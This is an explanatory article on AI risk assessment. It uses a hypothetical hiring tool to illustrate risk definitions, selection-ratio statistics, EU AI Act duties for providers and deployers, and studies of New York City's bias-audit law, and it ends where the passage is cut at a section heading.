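# Three types of AI risk assessment: assessing risks from AI use, classifying AI systems by risk level, and using AI to find risks

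## The three meanings of AI risk assessment

AI risk assessment most commonly means judging what harm an AI system could cause, how likely that harm is and how severe it would be. Companies and governments use the results to decide whether to release, buy or restrict a system. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), such decisions determine whether products that cost billions of dollars can be used at all.

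People also use the phrase for two other activities. Legislators sort AI systems into risk levels, with stricter rules for the higher levels, and security teams use AI to search software for weaknesses. Even people who examine single systems agree little on how to do it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023), a British survey of the field, found no standard process or common vocabulary.

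A hypothetical hiring tool illustrates the difference between the three activities. A software company sells private employers an AI system that reads job applications and ranks the applicants, so that a recruiter starts at the top of the list. Under European law, the software company is the tool's provider because it builds and markets the tool, and the employer is the deployer because it uses the tool in its own work.

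A use assessment covers the harms that one system may cause in one setting. If an employer uses software to rank job applicants, the assessor would ask which applicants the software could treat wrongly at that employer and what would protect them. Someone classifying the software would ask what risk level the law assigns to software of this kind and which duties come with that level. A security team using AI to look for flaws in the software would ask whether an outsider could read the stored applications or tamper with the ranking.

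### Hazard, harm, risk and residual risk

Safety engineers had worked out most of the vocabulary before anyone applied it to AI. *Safety aspects* (2014), also known as Guide 51, is published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who draft safety standards. It defines harm as injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures are in place.

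Hazard and risk are easy to confuse in conversation. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) illustrates the difference with the ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who wants to cross it. Crossing in a rowboat carries great risk, while crossing the same ocean on the liner Queen Elizabeth carries little. The ship is a safeguard, and further safeguards can make the risk as small as one likes but never bring it to zero.

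For the hiring tool, one hazard is past hiring records that favour one group of applicants, since a system trained on them may learn the same preference. Guide 51 splits the probability of harm into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. Here exposure is the number of people whose applications go through the tool, and the hazardous event is a ranking that puts a qualified applicant far down the list. A recruiter may still catch the mistake by reading the whole list, but not by stopping after the first twenty names. The risk that remains after the employer makes recruiters read further is the residual risk.

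Guide 51's definition of harm fits machinery better than hiring, because an applicant who loses a job offer to a biased ranking has no injury or damaged property. The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, so it covers discrimination. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's list of definitions, has 68 entries but does not define harm, hazard or residual risk. Yet Article 9(5) requires the residual risk of a high-risk system to stay at an acceptable level, as *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) points out.

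### Assessing a risk and managing it

Risk assessment means finding and judging a risk, while risk management also includes acting on it. Guide 51 divides assessment into analysis, which identifies hazards and estimates the risk, and evaluation, which decides whether the risk is tolerable. Reducing the risk is a separate activity, after which the assessor repeats the assessment on whatever risk remains. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats assessment as one module within a larger framework. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how AI developers argue that their systems are safe, management also includes controlling and monitoring risks, setting an acceptable level of risk and keeping formal records.

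People often conflate risk assessment with risk management, as Khlaaf (2023) complains in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. The confusion matters because even a thorough assessment can change nothing. An employer might establish that its hiring tool ranks older applicants too low, file the report and keep using the tool unchanged. In practice, the two also overlap somewhat. The Ada Lovelace Institute counts plans for countermeasures and monitoring among the usual components of an assessment. A use assessment can therefore reasonably include proposed measures, with the word "management" reserved for carrying them out.

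The evaluation step requires value judgments as well as measurement. Guide 51 defines tolerable risk based on the current values of society, and testing the hiring tool cannot determine how many wrongly rejected applicants society should accept. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the legal scholar Kaminski warned that the language of risk can make policy decisions look like technical ones. That danger is greatest during evaluation, when assessors decide whether an estimated risk is acceptable.

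### What "combination" leaves open

Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines risk almost exactly as Guide 51 does, as the "combination" of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. *Risk levels*, a public explanation by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, names the same two factors. Neither text explains how to combine them. Gasiola and colleagues searched the official documents, from the impact assessment that accompanied the draft Act to the Commission's later guidelines, and found no method of calculation.

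Multiplication is the obvious candidate. An assessor gives each possible harm E a probability P(E) and a severity score s(E), multiplies the two, and adds up the products for all the harms on the list:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

The hiring tool could cause two different harms. Harm A, perhaps a leak of every applicant's file, has a 1% chance of happening and a severity score of 100. Harm B, perhaps a week's delay in answering applicants, has a 50% chance and a severity score of 2. The two risks are equal by this rule, because 0.01 × 100 = 1 and 0.5 × 2 = 1.

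Other rules treat the two harms differently. Under what Gasiola and colleagues call a severity-first approach, the assessor sets a cut-off for severity, say 50, and estimates probabilities only for the harms above it, which excludes harm B. A probability-first approach with a cut-off of 10% keeps only harm B. All three rules are "combinations" of probability and severity, but each gives a different result for the same two harms.

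| Rule | Harm A (1%, severity 100) | Harm B (50%, severity 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply | 1 | 1 |
| Severity first, cut-off 50 | Goes forward | Drops out |
| Probability first, cut-off 10% | Drops out | Goes forward |

In a 1981 paper that drew heavily on the debate over nuclear reactors, Kaplan and Garrick rejected measuring risk by multiplying likelihood by consequences. They thought it misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They instead defined risk as a list of scenarios, each with its likelihood and consequences, plus a row for the scenarios that nobody has thought of. This list preserves the difference between a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance, but a regulator who must decide which AI systems get strict rules still needs some way to rank them.

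Multiplication also assumes that severity scores are real quantities. They may be for money, but for interference with privacy or free expression, Gasiola and colleagues suggest that assessors can at least rank the harms. A ranking is not enough to justify multiplying the scores. If harm B's score of 2 means only that it is less severe than harm A, which scored 100, then a score of 3 would serve equally well, and B's product would rise to 1.5 and exceed A's. Verbal scales have a similar weakness. In an example of Khlaaf's, a language model produces biased text, with "critical" severity and "occasional" likelihood. "Occasional" covers everything from one in a thousand to one in ten, a hundredfold range.

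The probability also depends on what the assessor counts as the event. Suppose the hiring tool has a 0.1% chance of wrongly burying any given application, and an employer receives 5,000 applications a year. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake during the year is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99.3%, and the average is five mistakes a year. An assessor could truthfully report the risk as one in a thousand or as a near certainty. Gasiola and colleagues expect some providers and deployers to choose whichever interpretation yields the lower risk level, a practice they call "risk hacking". They propose requiring estimates under several interpretations.

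They argue that the AI Act is meant to put severity first and then balance the risk against the system's purpose and the burden of regulation. Their best evidence is the list of forbidden practices. The Act bans police from identifying people remotely and in real time in public places, with some exceptions, and the ban does not depend on how often harm results. Some of the other prohibitions do ask whether significant harm is likely, which they explain as a second step after severity. The argument fits the structure of the Act well, but it is an interpretation that the wording of Article 3(2) does not require.

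### The three types side by side

Four questions are enough to tell the three activities apart.

| | Use assessment | Classification by risk level | Search for flaws with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do people examine? | One AI system in one setting | A kind of AI system or model, by its purpose or abilities | Software or another system, which need not contain AI |
| Who examines it? | Staff of the provider or deployer, sometimes with outsiders | Lawmakers define the levels; providers and deployers often place their own systems | Security staff or researchers, with AI as their instrument |
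| When? | Usually before use begins, and again as the system changes | Usually before the system reaches the market | During development or after release |
| What comes out? | A list of harms and measures | A risk level, with the duties attached to it | A list of suspected weaknesses |

The second question has the most varied answers in a use assessment. The Ada Lovelace Institute contrasts a Canadian process, in which the project team decides which risks matter most, with one from Britain's National Health Service that gives patients, doctors and nurses a say. The institute regards the ranking of risks as subjective, so the choice of who ranks them affects the result. For example, a software company asked about the hiring tool may think first of lawsuits, which would not be a rejected applicant's first concern.

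In classification, lawmakers judge the risk of a whole category of systems in advance, and each provider then checks whether its product belongs to that category. The risk level depends largely on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider states in its instructions, sales material and documentation. The hiring tool can therefore receive a risk level before anyone has measured its errors. It can also have the same level at two employers even if one has recruiters read every application and the other interviews only the top ten. A use assessment should give different results for these two employers.

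In a search for flaws, AI does the examining instead of being examined. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which Microsoft used AI to find vulnerabilities in bootloaders, the small programs that start up a computer. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could use to do harm, and many flaws are not vulnerabilities. The same kind of search could cover both the hiring tool and the employer's ordinary payroll software. It produces something closer to a list of hazards than a list of risks, because finding a weakness in the code is not enough to determine how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do.

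This three-way division organises what governments, companies and researchers do in public. It is not an official standard, and other divisions are possible. Kaminski distinguishes at least four models of risk regulation by how they handle accountability: the heavily quantitative analysis that American agencies developed from the 1960s to the 1980s, assessment as a form of democratic oversight, a British model that directs regulators' effort to the largest risks, and the risk management that organisations apply to themselves. She also argues that treating harms as risks is a choice, one that tends to assume the technology will be used and usually leaves injured people without compensation. A good assessment of the hiring tool may protect future applicants, but it does not help an applicant who has already lost the job.

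### Catalogues of risks and borderline cases

A catalogue of AI risks is separate from the three types of assessment. The best example is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of 1,725 entries that Slattery, Saeri and colleagues compiled from 74 existing frameworks (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2026). They sort the entries by cause and by area of harm. The first scheme records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether it is caused on purpose, and whether this happens before or after the system goes into use. The second has seven areas, ranging from discrimination to failures of AI systems themselves.

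The repository helps assessors decide what to look for, partly because it shows where one term has several meanings. "Privacy", for instance, can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. Someone assessing the hiring tool could use the entries on unfair discrimination and on unequal accuracy across groups as prompts. But the repository lists what could go wrong with AI in general and does not assess any particular system. Slattery and colleagues left out documents that dealt mainly with the process of risk assessment. Khlaaf had already objected in 2023 that such collections do not show how a harm applies to a given system or how probable it is there.

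Some practices fall under more than one of the three types. One is Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about a government project that ends by assigning the project a level from I to IV. Another is a capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do, when its results can place the model in a stricter level.

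## Assessing the harms of one particular use

A use assessment leads to a decision about whether and how to use an AI system. Published methods divide the work differently, but most include the same eight steps. Assessors describe the system and its setting, list the people it affects, identify possible harms, and estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. They then choose safeguards, judge the remaining risk, decide whether to go ahead, and monitor the system in use.

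Suppose a furniture retailer that receives about 5,000 job applications a year wants to use the hiring tool. The tool would rank the applications, and the top quarter would become the shortlist. The retailer's personnel department does the assessment, with information from the software company that sells the tool. All figures in this example are hypothetical.

### Describing the system and the people it affects

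Assessors need to describe more than the software. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes six parts of an AI application that can each bring their own risks: the general field of use, the specific use, the context, the data, the model and the prompt (the text that steers the model). "Hiring and promotion" is a field of use. Analysing videos of job interviews is a specific use within it, with risks that a tool for reading written applications does not have. The context includes who works with the output and where it goes next. If the retailer passed its rankings to an outside recruitment agency, it would create risks that do not exist while the rankings stay inside the company. The scheme is a proposal, illustrated with an example but not tried out in organisations.

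No single person is likely to know all of this. The software company knows how it trained the tool, and the retailer knows how its recruiters work. If the tool runs on a general-purpose model from a third company, neither may know much about that model's training data. Under the University of California AI Council's guide to assessing AI for the university's administration, assessors should count as a risk anything they lack the information to judge, including when a supplier declines to disclose that information.

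The hiring tool mainly affects applicants, but it also affects recruiters, who may come to rely on its ranking. Assessors should divide the applicants into groups before they estimate anything, because an average can hide what happens to a small group. Suppose 100 of the 5,000 applicants have long employment gaps because of illness. The tool wrongly ranks 40% of them far down the list, but only 1% of the other 4,900. That makes 40 + 49 = 89 mistakes, an overall error rate of 1.8%, which looks harmless.

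### Identifying the harms

One way to find harms is to describe the use in increasing detail and ask at each stage what could go wrong. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) recommends this kind of "what-if" analysis. It starts with a general scenario, such as AI in law enforcement, and moves to specific ones, such as facial recognition, checking each for legal duties and rights that the system might violate. For the retailer, the general scenario is that software ranks applicants. In a more specific scenario, software trained on past employees' records ranks applicants for warehouse jobs, and recruiters never open an application below the cut-off. These details point to particular harms rather than just a general possibility of unfairness.

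A checklist is an easier way to do part of this assessment. The UC AI Council's guide lists five risks for an initial assessment and eight more for a full one, each with factors that increase or reduce it. It includes hiring among the areas of "highly consequential decisions", so the retailer's tool would have at least one of the listed risks. Factors that reduce this risk include having a person check the results and giving applicants the right to be judged by a person instead.

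Less obviously, the guide lists removing personal details from the data as an aggravating factor for bias, because it can reduce accuracy or affect decisions about fairness. For example, if the software company deleted every applicant's sex from the records, the retailer's tool could still favour men based on other details, such as hobbies or career gaps, and nobody could check whether it did.

### What a selection ratio can show

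The retailer tests the tool on 200 applications, 100 from men and 100 from women. The tool shortlists 30 of the men and 20 of the women. The selection ratio is the women's rate divided by the men's:

Selection ratio = (20 / 100) ÷ (30 / 100) ≈ 0.67

In 1978, American federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb for such cases. If a group's selection rate was less than 0.8 times the highest group's rate, the agencies would generally treat the difference as evidence that the procedure worked against the group with the lower rate. The retailer's ratio is clearly below 0.8, although four more women on the shortlist would have brought it up to that threshold.

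Men and women fared differently in this test, which is a good reason to investigate, but the result does not show why. Chance is one possible explanation. If the tool treated both sexes alike, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would still appear in about one test in seven. With 1,000 men, 1,000 women and the same percentages, a gap that large would appear less than once in a million tests. The ratio is 0.67 in both cases, so assessors have to report the number of applicants along with the ratio.

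The mix of jobs could also produce the gap. Suppose that more of the men applied for warehouse jobs, which had more vacancies per applicant:

| Job | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 24 of 60 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Office | 6 of 40 (15%) | 12 of 80 (15%) |
| Both together | 30 of 100 (30%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

Within each job, the selection ratio is exactly 1. The retailer might still want to know why so few women apply for warehouse work, but it would not find out by changing the ranking.

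Suppose instead that all 200 people applied for the same job. Two recruiters read every application without seeing the ranking and consider 25 of the men and 25 of the women well qualified. The tool had shortlisted 22 of those men but only 15 of those women. It missed 12% of the qualified men and 40% of the qualified women, which is much closer to the harm the retailer is worried about. However, the comparison is reliable only if the recruiters' judgment is, and they may share the tool's preference for men if it learned that preference from their past decisions.

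A ratio above 0.8 would not show that the tool is fair either. The tool could shortlist men and women at equal rates and still rank applicants over fifty, or applicants from an ethnic minority, too low. To check for ethnic bias, the retailer would need data on ethnic origin, which European data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The EU AI Act makes an exception that allows such data to be used to test high-risk systems for bias, but until 2026 it covered only the systems' providers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, extended the exception to deployers because they can cause bias too. Under the amendments, as reproduced online in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the check must be strictly necessary, other data must be insufficient, and the deployer must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The amendments do not require deployers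 to run these checks.

### The risk matrix and the problem with totals

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Assessors often score both from 1 to 5 and multiply them to give each harm a score between 1 and 25. The options the UC AI Council mentions for its campuses include scoring from 1 to 5 and marking each risk as absent, mitigated or unmitigated.

Suppose that the retailer is choosing between the hiring tool and a competing product. It considers four harms and gives each the same severity for both products, so that only the likelihoods differ:

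| Harm | Hiring tool (likelihood × severity) | Competing product (likelihood × severity) |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified women rank too low | 4 × 5 = 20 | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| Outsiders obtain applicants' files | 1 × 4 = 4 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Rejected applicants receive a wrong explanation | 1 × 2 = 2 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Applicants wait longer for an answer | 2 × 1 = 2 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| Total | 28 | 28 |

The two products have the same total and average risk scores, but the hiring tool has one grave problem, while its competitor has several moderate ones. The UC AI Council warns that a low score on one factor can offset a high score on another, "resulting in a total score that obscures a significant risk". Multiplying ranks is already questionable, and adding the results makes the problem worse, because a low score for a slightly longer wait for an answer can then offset a high score for discrimination.

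The obvious remedy is to assess each harm separately. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) offers a method for EU-funded researchers. The European Commission published it, but not as official guidance. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the method uses four levels of likelihood and four of severity for each right, without numerical scores or averaging across rights. A severe effect on non-discrimination would therefore stay visible however well the tool protected privacy. The drawback is that the method does not rank products. If one tool were worse for equal treatment and another worse for privacy, someone at the retailer would have to decide which mattered more and defend the choice.

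The UC AI Council suggests two possible triggers for further discussion: specific risks that a campus names in advance, or a maximum number of unmitigated risks. The first would prompt discussion of the hiring tool if the campus had named discrimination. The second could repeat the problem with totals, because a single serious risk could go unmitigated without exceeding the maximum.

### Measures, residual risk and the decision

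The retailer could ask the software company to find out why the tool misses so many qualified women. If the tool penalises career gaps, for example, the company could remove that feature and test again. The retailer could also act on its own by having recruiters read further down the list. Suppose it does this and, in the test, recruiters read the 50 applications after the shortlist. They find six of the ten women the tool missed and two of the three men.

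| | Qualified women missed | Qualified men missed |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 10 of 25 (40%) | 3 of 25 (12%) |
| With further reading | 4 of 25 (16%) | 1 of 25 (4%) |

If these rates held for a year in which 2,500 women and 2,500 men applied and a quarter of each group was well qualified, the retailer would miss about 100 qualified women instead of 250, and 25 qualified men instead of 75. The gap between the groups' miss rates shrinks from 28 percentage points to 12, but a qualified woman is now four times as likely to be missed as a qualified man, up from 3.3 times. The measure greatly reduces the number of people harmed, but someone who cares mainly about equal treatment may see no improvement.

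More testing cannot resolve that disagreement, so it matters who makes the decision. The UC AI Council lets each campus set its own acceptable level of risk but requires that an authorized employee decide whether to accept, avoid, reduce or transfer a risk. It also wants the approval on file. For the retailer, this means a named manager decides whether to accept the risk to the 100 qualified women.

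Monitoring begins once recruiters use the tool. The UC AI Council recommends repeating the assessment at regular intervals and whenever someone considers the system for a new use or with new data. The retailer could, for example, calculate the selection ratio every month. With around 420 applications a month, half of them from women, the ratio would fall below 0.8 by chance in about one month out of ten even if the tool were unbiased, which means about one false alarm a year. Pooling twelve months of applications would remove nearly all the false alarms, but a real fault could then go unnoticed for most of a year.

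### The steps in the main public frameworks

The best-known American framework is the *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, released in January 2023. It is voluntary and applies to any industry. In Irigoyen and colleagues' summary of its four functions, organisations govern risk through oversight and accountability, map the context and the people with a stake in it, measure likelihood and impact, and manage the risks through controls and monitoring. Governing covers the standing arrangements that support the other three functions, such as who may approve a system.

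ISO and IEC, the standards bodies behind Guide 51, have two relevant documents. ISO/IEC 23894, from 2023, gives guidance on managing AI risks. According to Irigoyen and colleagues, it contains techniques to identify, analyse, evaluate and treat them, in line with ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management. The steps correspond roughly as follows:

| Step | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 23894 |
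|---|---|---|
| Describe the system and its setting | Map | Establish the context |
| List the people affected | Map | Establish the context |
| Identify harms | Map | Identify |
| Estimate likelihood and severity | Map and measure | Analyse |
| Choose measures | Manage | Treat |
| Judge the residual risk and decide | Manage | Evaluate, before and after treatment |
| Monitor | Measure and manage | Monitor and review |

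Unlike Guide 51, ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. A retailer that looks only at its own objectives might therefore record a biased ranking as the risk of a lawsuit, without describing what the applicant loses. ISO/IEC 42005, which the two bodies published in May 2025, is more useful here because it covers an AI system's effects on individuals, groups and society. It gives guidance on when to assess those effects and how to document them, including benefits, failures and foreseeable misuse. An organisation can use it for the assessment and ISO/IEC 23894 for the wider process. Both are guidance, but a company can have its AI management certified against a third standard, ISO/IEC 42001.

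In July 2024, NIST published a generative AI supplement to its framework, and in April 2026 it published an outline for another on critical infrastructure. It is now replacing the framework with a new version. According to the web edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Depending on how NIST carries out that instruction, the new version may offer less help with discrimination, the main concern about a hiring tool.

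On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the successor for public comment under the name SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. "SI" stands for super intelligence. NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (2017, last revised September 2026) uses that term for the agency's general work on AI, with pictures for health, energy, cars and manufacturing, so the new name does not mean that the framework is only for systems cleverer than people. The draft's diagram still has the four functions of govern, map, measure and manage, so the final version will probably keep the same sequence of steps.

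### The provider's duty under Article 9

The EU AI Act makes part of this work compulsory for high-risk systems, including recruitment software. Its rules for such software apply from 2 December 2027, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. Article 9 requires the provider, in this case the software company, to maintain a risk management system throughout the product's life, so a single report before the first sale is not enough.

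The provider must identify the known and foreseeable risks that the system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use it for its intended purpose. It must also estimate the risks of misuse that it can reasonably foresee. For example, an employer could use the hiring tool's ranking to decide whom to dismiss. After the sale, the provider must also evaluate any further risks it learns about from customers.

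Article 9 also sets an order for the measures. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It then adds controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. If the hiring tool penalises career gaps and the software company could have removed that feature, mentioning it in the manual is not enough. The company must also test the tool against metrics and thresholds it set beforehand, and the residual risk must be acceptable. The 2026 amendments did not change the wording of Article 9.

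The Act gives little guidance on which risks to look for, so a provider that wants a list to start from will have to find one elsewhere. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, split Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements, which four raters sorted. Only a minority dealt directly with sources of risk specific to AI, such as incomplete training data. Most prescribed processes or documents, and the duty to set up a risk management system could have come from ISO 31000, which is not specific to AI. The raters were AI engineers and researchers, and lawyers might have sorted some requirements differently. The number of requirements of each kind is also a poor guide to their importance, since reducing the residual risk to an acceptable level may take more work than writing a dozen documents.

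### Which deployers Article 27 covers

Article 27 requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using a high-risk system. According to Ferrigno and colleagues, the assessment must describe the process in which the deployer will use the system, how long and how often it will be used, and the categories of people it is likely to affect. It must also state the specific risks of harm to those people, the arrangements for human oversight, and what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain. Article 27(3), as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* (2024), requires the deployer to notify the market surveillance authority of the results. Unlike Article 9, Article 27 sets no limit on the residual risk.

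The duty covers two groups of deployers, according to *Article 27*, the European Commission's online copy of the provision. The first group is bodies governed by public law and private entities that provide public services. They must assess almost every system on the Act's list of high-risk uses. *EU AI Act unpacked*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, explains that the one exception is safety components in critical infrastructure such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity. The second group is public or private deployers of systems that judge people's creditworthiness or that assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance.

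A private employer that uses a hiring tool is therefore outside Article 27, unless it provides public services. The Act does not define public services. The European Commission's *Recital 96*, a copy of the explanatory passage that belongs to the article, gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples. For the same hiring tool, the answers would be:

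| Employer | Assessment under Article 27? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture retailer | No | It is private and provides no public service |
| City council | Yes | Public law governs it |
| Private hospital | Probably | It provides healthcare |
| Private bank | No | The bank's duty concerns its credit scoring, not its recruitment |

Read literally, Article 27 depends on what kind of organisation the deployer is, so the hospital would have to do an assessment even when it uses the tool to hire accountants. A court might read the provision more narrowly, because the recital concerns services that matter to the public. On either reading, the city council has to assess the risk to applicants' rights and the retailer does not, although a woman whom the tool ranks too low loses as much at either one.

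Whether or not Article 27 applies, the retailer has the duties that Article 26 places on deployers of high-risk systems, which Ferrigno and colleagues list. It must put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the tool, tell the provider about risks and suspend use if necessary. It must also inform people when the tool helps to make decisions about them. EU data protection law also requires a data protection impact assessment when processing personal data is likely to create a high risk, and ranking thousands of applicants by software would very probably qualify. Liebermann (2026), in *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation*, reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, published a draft template for these assessments in April 2026.

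The overlap between the two assessments was disputed in 2026. According to *AI Omnibus*, a commentary from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), some companies wanted to abolish the fundamental rights assessment, and there was a danger that the data protection assessment would in effect replace it. ECNL objected that organisations do not publish data protection assessments and that, in practice, these assessments do not cover all fundamental rights. The amended Article 27 keeps the fundamental rights assessment but lets deployers refer to, or copy in, the relevant parts of the data protection assessment.

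ECNL had recommended cross-references and welcomed the result. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, is warier and fears a shortcut that narrows the assessment to data protection (*AI Omnibus analysis*, 2026). Much will depend on the questionnaire that the Commission's AI Office has to produce for deployers. The Commission has asked for comments on a draft (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). Separate questions about discrimination would make it harder to limit the assessment to data protection.

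### What an assessor on site can find out

The great strength of a use assessment is that it can account for what happens at one workplace. Piorkowski and colleagues argue that how a model is used determines which of its risks matter. A low rate of false summaries may be tolerable when a model summarizes film reviews but dangerous when it summarizes legal contracts.

An assessor can also check whether staff follow a protective measure in practice. Suppose a second employer has the same tool, the same kind of applicants and the same written rule that recruiters must read the next 50 applications, but its computer records show that they do so for only one vacancy in three. If the vacancies are otherwise alike, the measure prevents only a third of the mistakes it would prevent if recruiters always followed it. This employer would then miss about 200 qualified women a year, compared with 100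 at the retailer.

Applicants can point out problems that neither the records nor the software company would reveal. A blind applicant might report that the online form times out before a screen reader reaches the end, so the tool receives incomplete applications and ranks them last. A longer time limit would fix this without any change to the AI. The UC AI Council counts it in a system's favour when the organisation has consulted the affected groups, dealt with their concerns and documented the outcome.

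## What use assessments catch and what they miss

In November 2022, Australian researchers Xia, Lu and colleagues searched for AI risk assessment frameworks that organisations could already use. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (2023) describes the 16 they selected, nine of them from governments. Thirteen of the frameworks set out definite steps, and all thirteen used questionnaires. Someone answers a fixed list of questions about the system's data, purpose and users, and the answers determine which risks the assessment identifies.

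Xia and colleagues objected that such answers depend heavily on the assessor's own beliefs and experience. For example, the software company's staff might say yes when asked whether the hiring tool's training data were representative, only because no customer had ever complained. The frameworks were also weak on what happens after risks are identified. Four did not cover protective measures, and only two covered the risks that remain after such measures or result from them, both very briefly.

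These findings are now mainly of historical interest. The NIST framework in the sample, for instance, was a 2022 draft. Xia and colleagues also read the frameworks but did not observe anyone using them, so they could show that questionnaires leave room for bias but not how often the answers are wrong. Measuring how often they are wrong takes evidence from real assessments. New York City requires employers to publish some, and Amsterdam gave journalists unusual access to one.

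### Counting New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

Such an audit is much narrower than a use assessment. It covers only sex, race and ethnicity, and its main result is a set of selection ratios, which the law calls impact ratios. The law requires employers to publish these ratios but sets no minimum for passing.

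For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for these audits in autumn 2023. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Only 14 of the 267 employers with vacancies in the city at the time, or about 5%, had posted an audit.

This does not mean that 95% of employers were breaking the law. Local Law 144 covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those made by people. The furniture retailer's tool would be covered, because the retailer bases its shortlist only on the ranking, taking the top quarter. A competitor could use the same tool, decide that its recruiters give more weight to work experience, and post nothing.

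Outsiders can't distinguish this competitor from an employer that uses no such tool or one that ignores the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The study therefore shows only how many employers visibly complied, not how many broke the law. Most of the employers it covered recruit Cornell University graduates, so it may not reflect warehouse or restaurant jobs. It is better evidence of what applicants can find out. The students clicked through an average of 19 pages looking for an audit and often ran out of time, and most job seekers would presumably give up sooner.

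### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool for one type of job. In 53% of the audits, at least one selection ratio was below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule.

Wright and colleagues had found only nine ratios below 0.8 among 386. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because one counts audits and the other counts ratios. The 386 ratios came from 13 reports, an average of about 30 each. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, a report with 30 ratios would have about a 50% chance of containing at least one low ratio (1 − 0.977^30 ≈ 0.50). An employers' association could therefore truthfully say that 98% of ratios were above the threshold even if half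 of the reports contained one below it.

The published ratios may also be better than the unpublished ones. An employer that posts a low ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit, so its lawyers may decide that a fine for posting nothing is the smaller risk. Wright and colleagues cite interviews in which auditors described clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private. Some auditors also believed that many, perhaps most, tools on the market would have ratios below 0.8.

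Even a published ratio can be misleading if many applicants do not state their sex or race, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants. Suppose the hiring tool shortlists 30 of 100 men and 27 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, but another 40 applicants have not stated their sex. If all 40 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 27/140, or 19%, and the ratio would fall to 0.64. If the tool shortlisted them all instead, the ratio would rise to about 1.6.

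Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They concede that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to a single group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%. The true number of low ratios is unknown, but in many cases where the audits report no problem, they cannot rule one out.

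The statistic required by law can also fail to reflect how the employer uses the scores. For tools that score applicants, the law requires auditors to compare the share of each group that scored above the median. Suppose the hiring tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each are above the median, so the published ratio is 1. The retailer shortlists only the top quarter, which could be 30 men and 20 women, a ratio of 0.67. The auditor would have followed the law but missed the harm to applicants.

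Some audits did not use the employer's own data. The law lets auditors pool records from several employers, or use "test data" when there are too few real records. Auditors used test data in 16% of the reports, and in some cases the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so those scores could not show anything about how the tool treats real people.

### How well the city enforced the law

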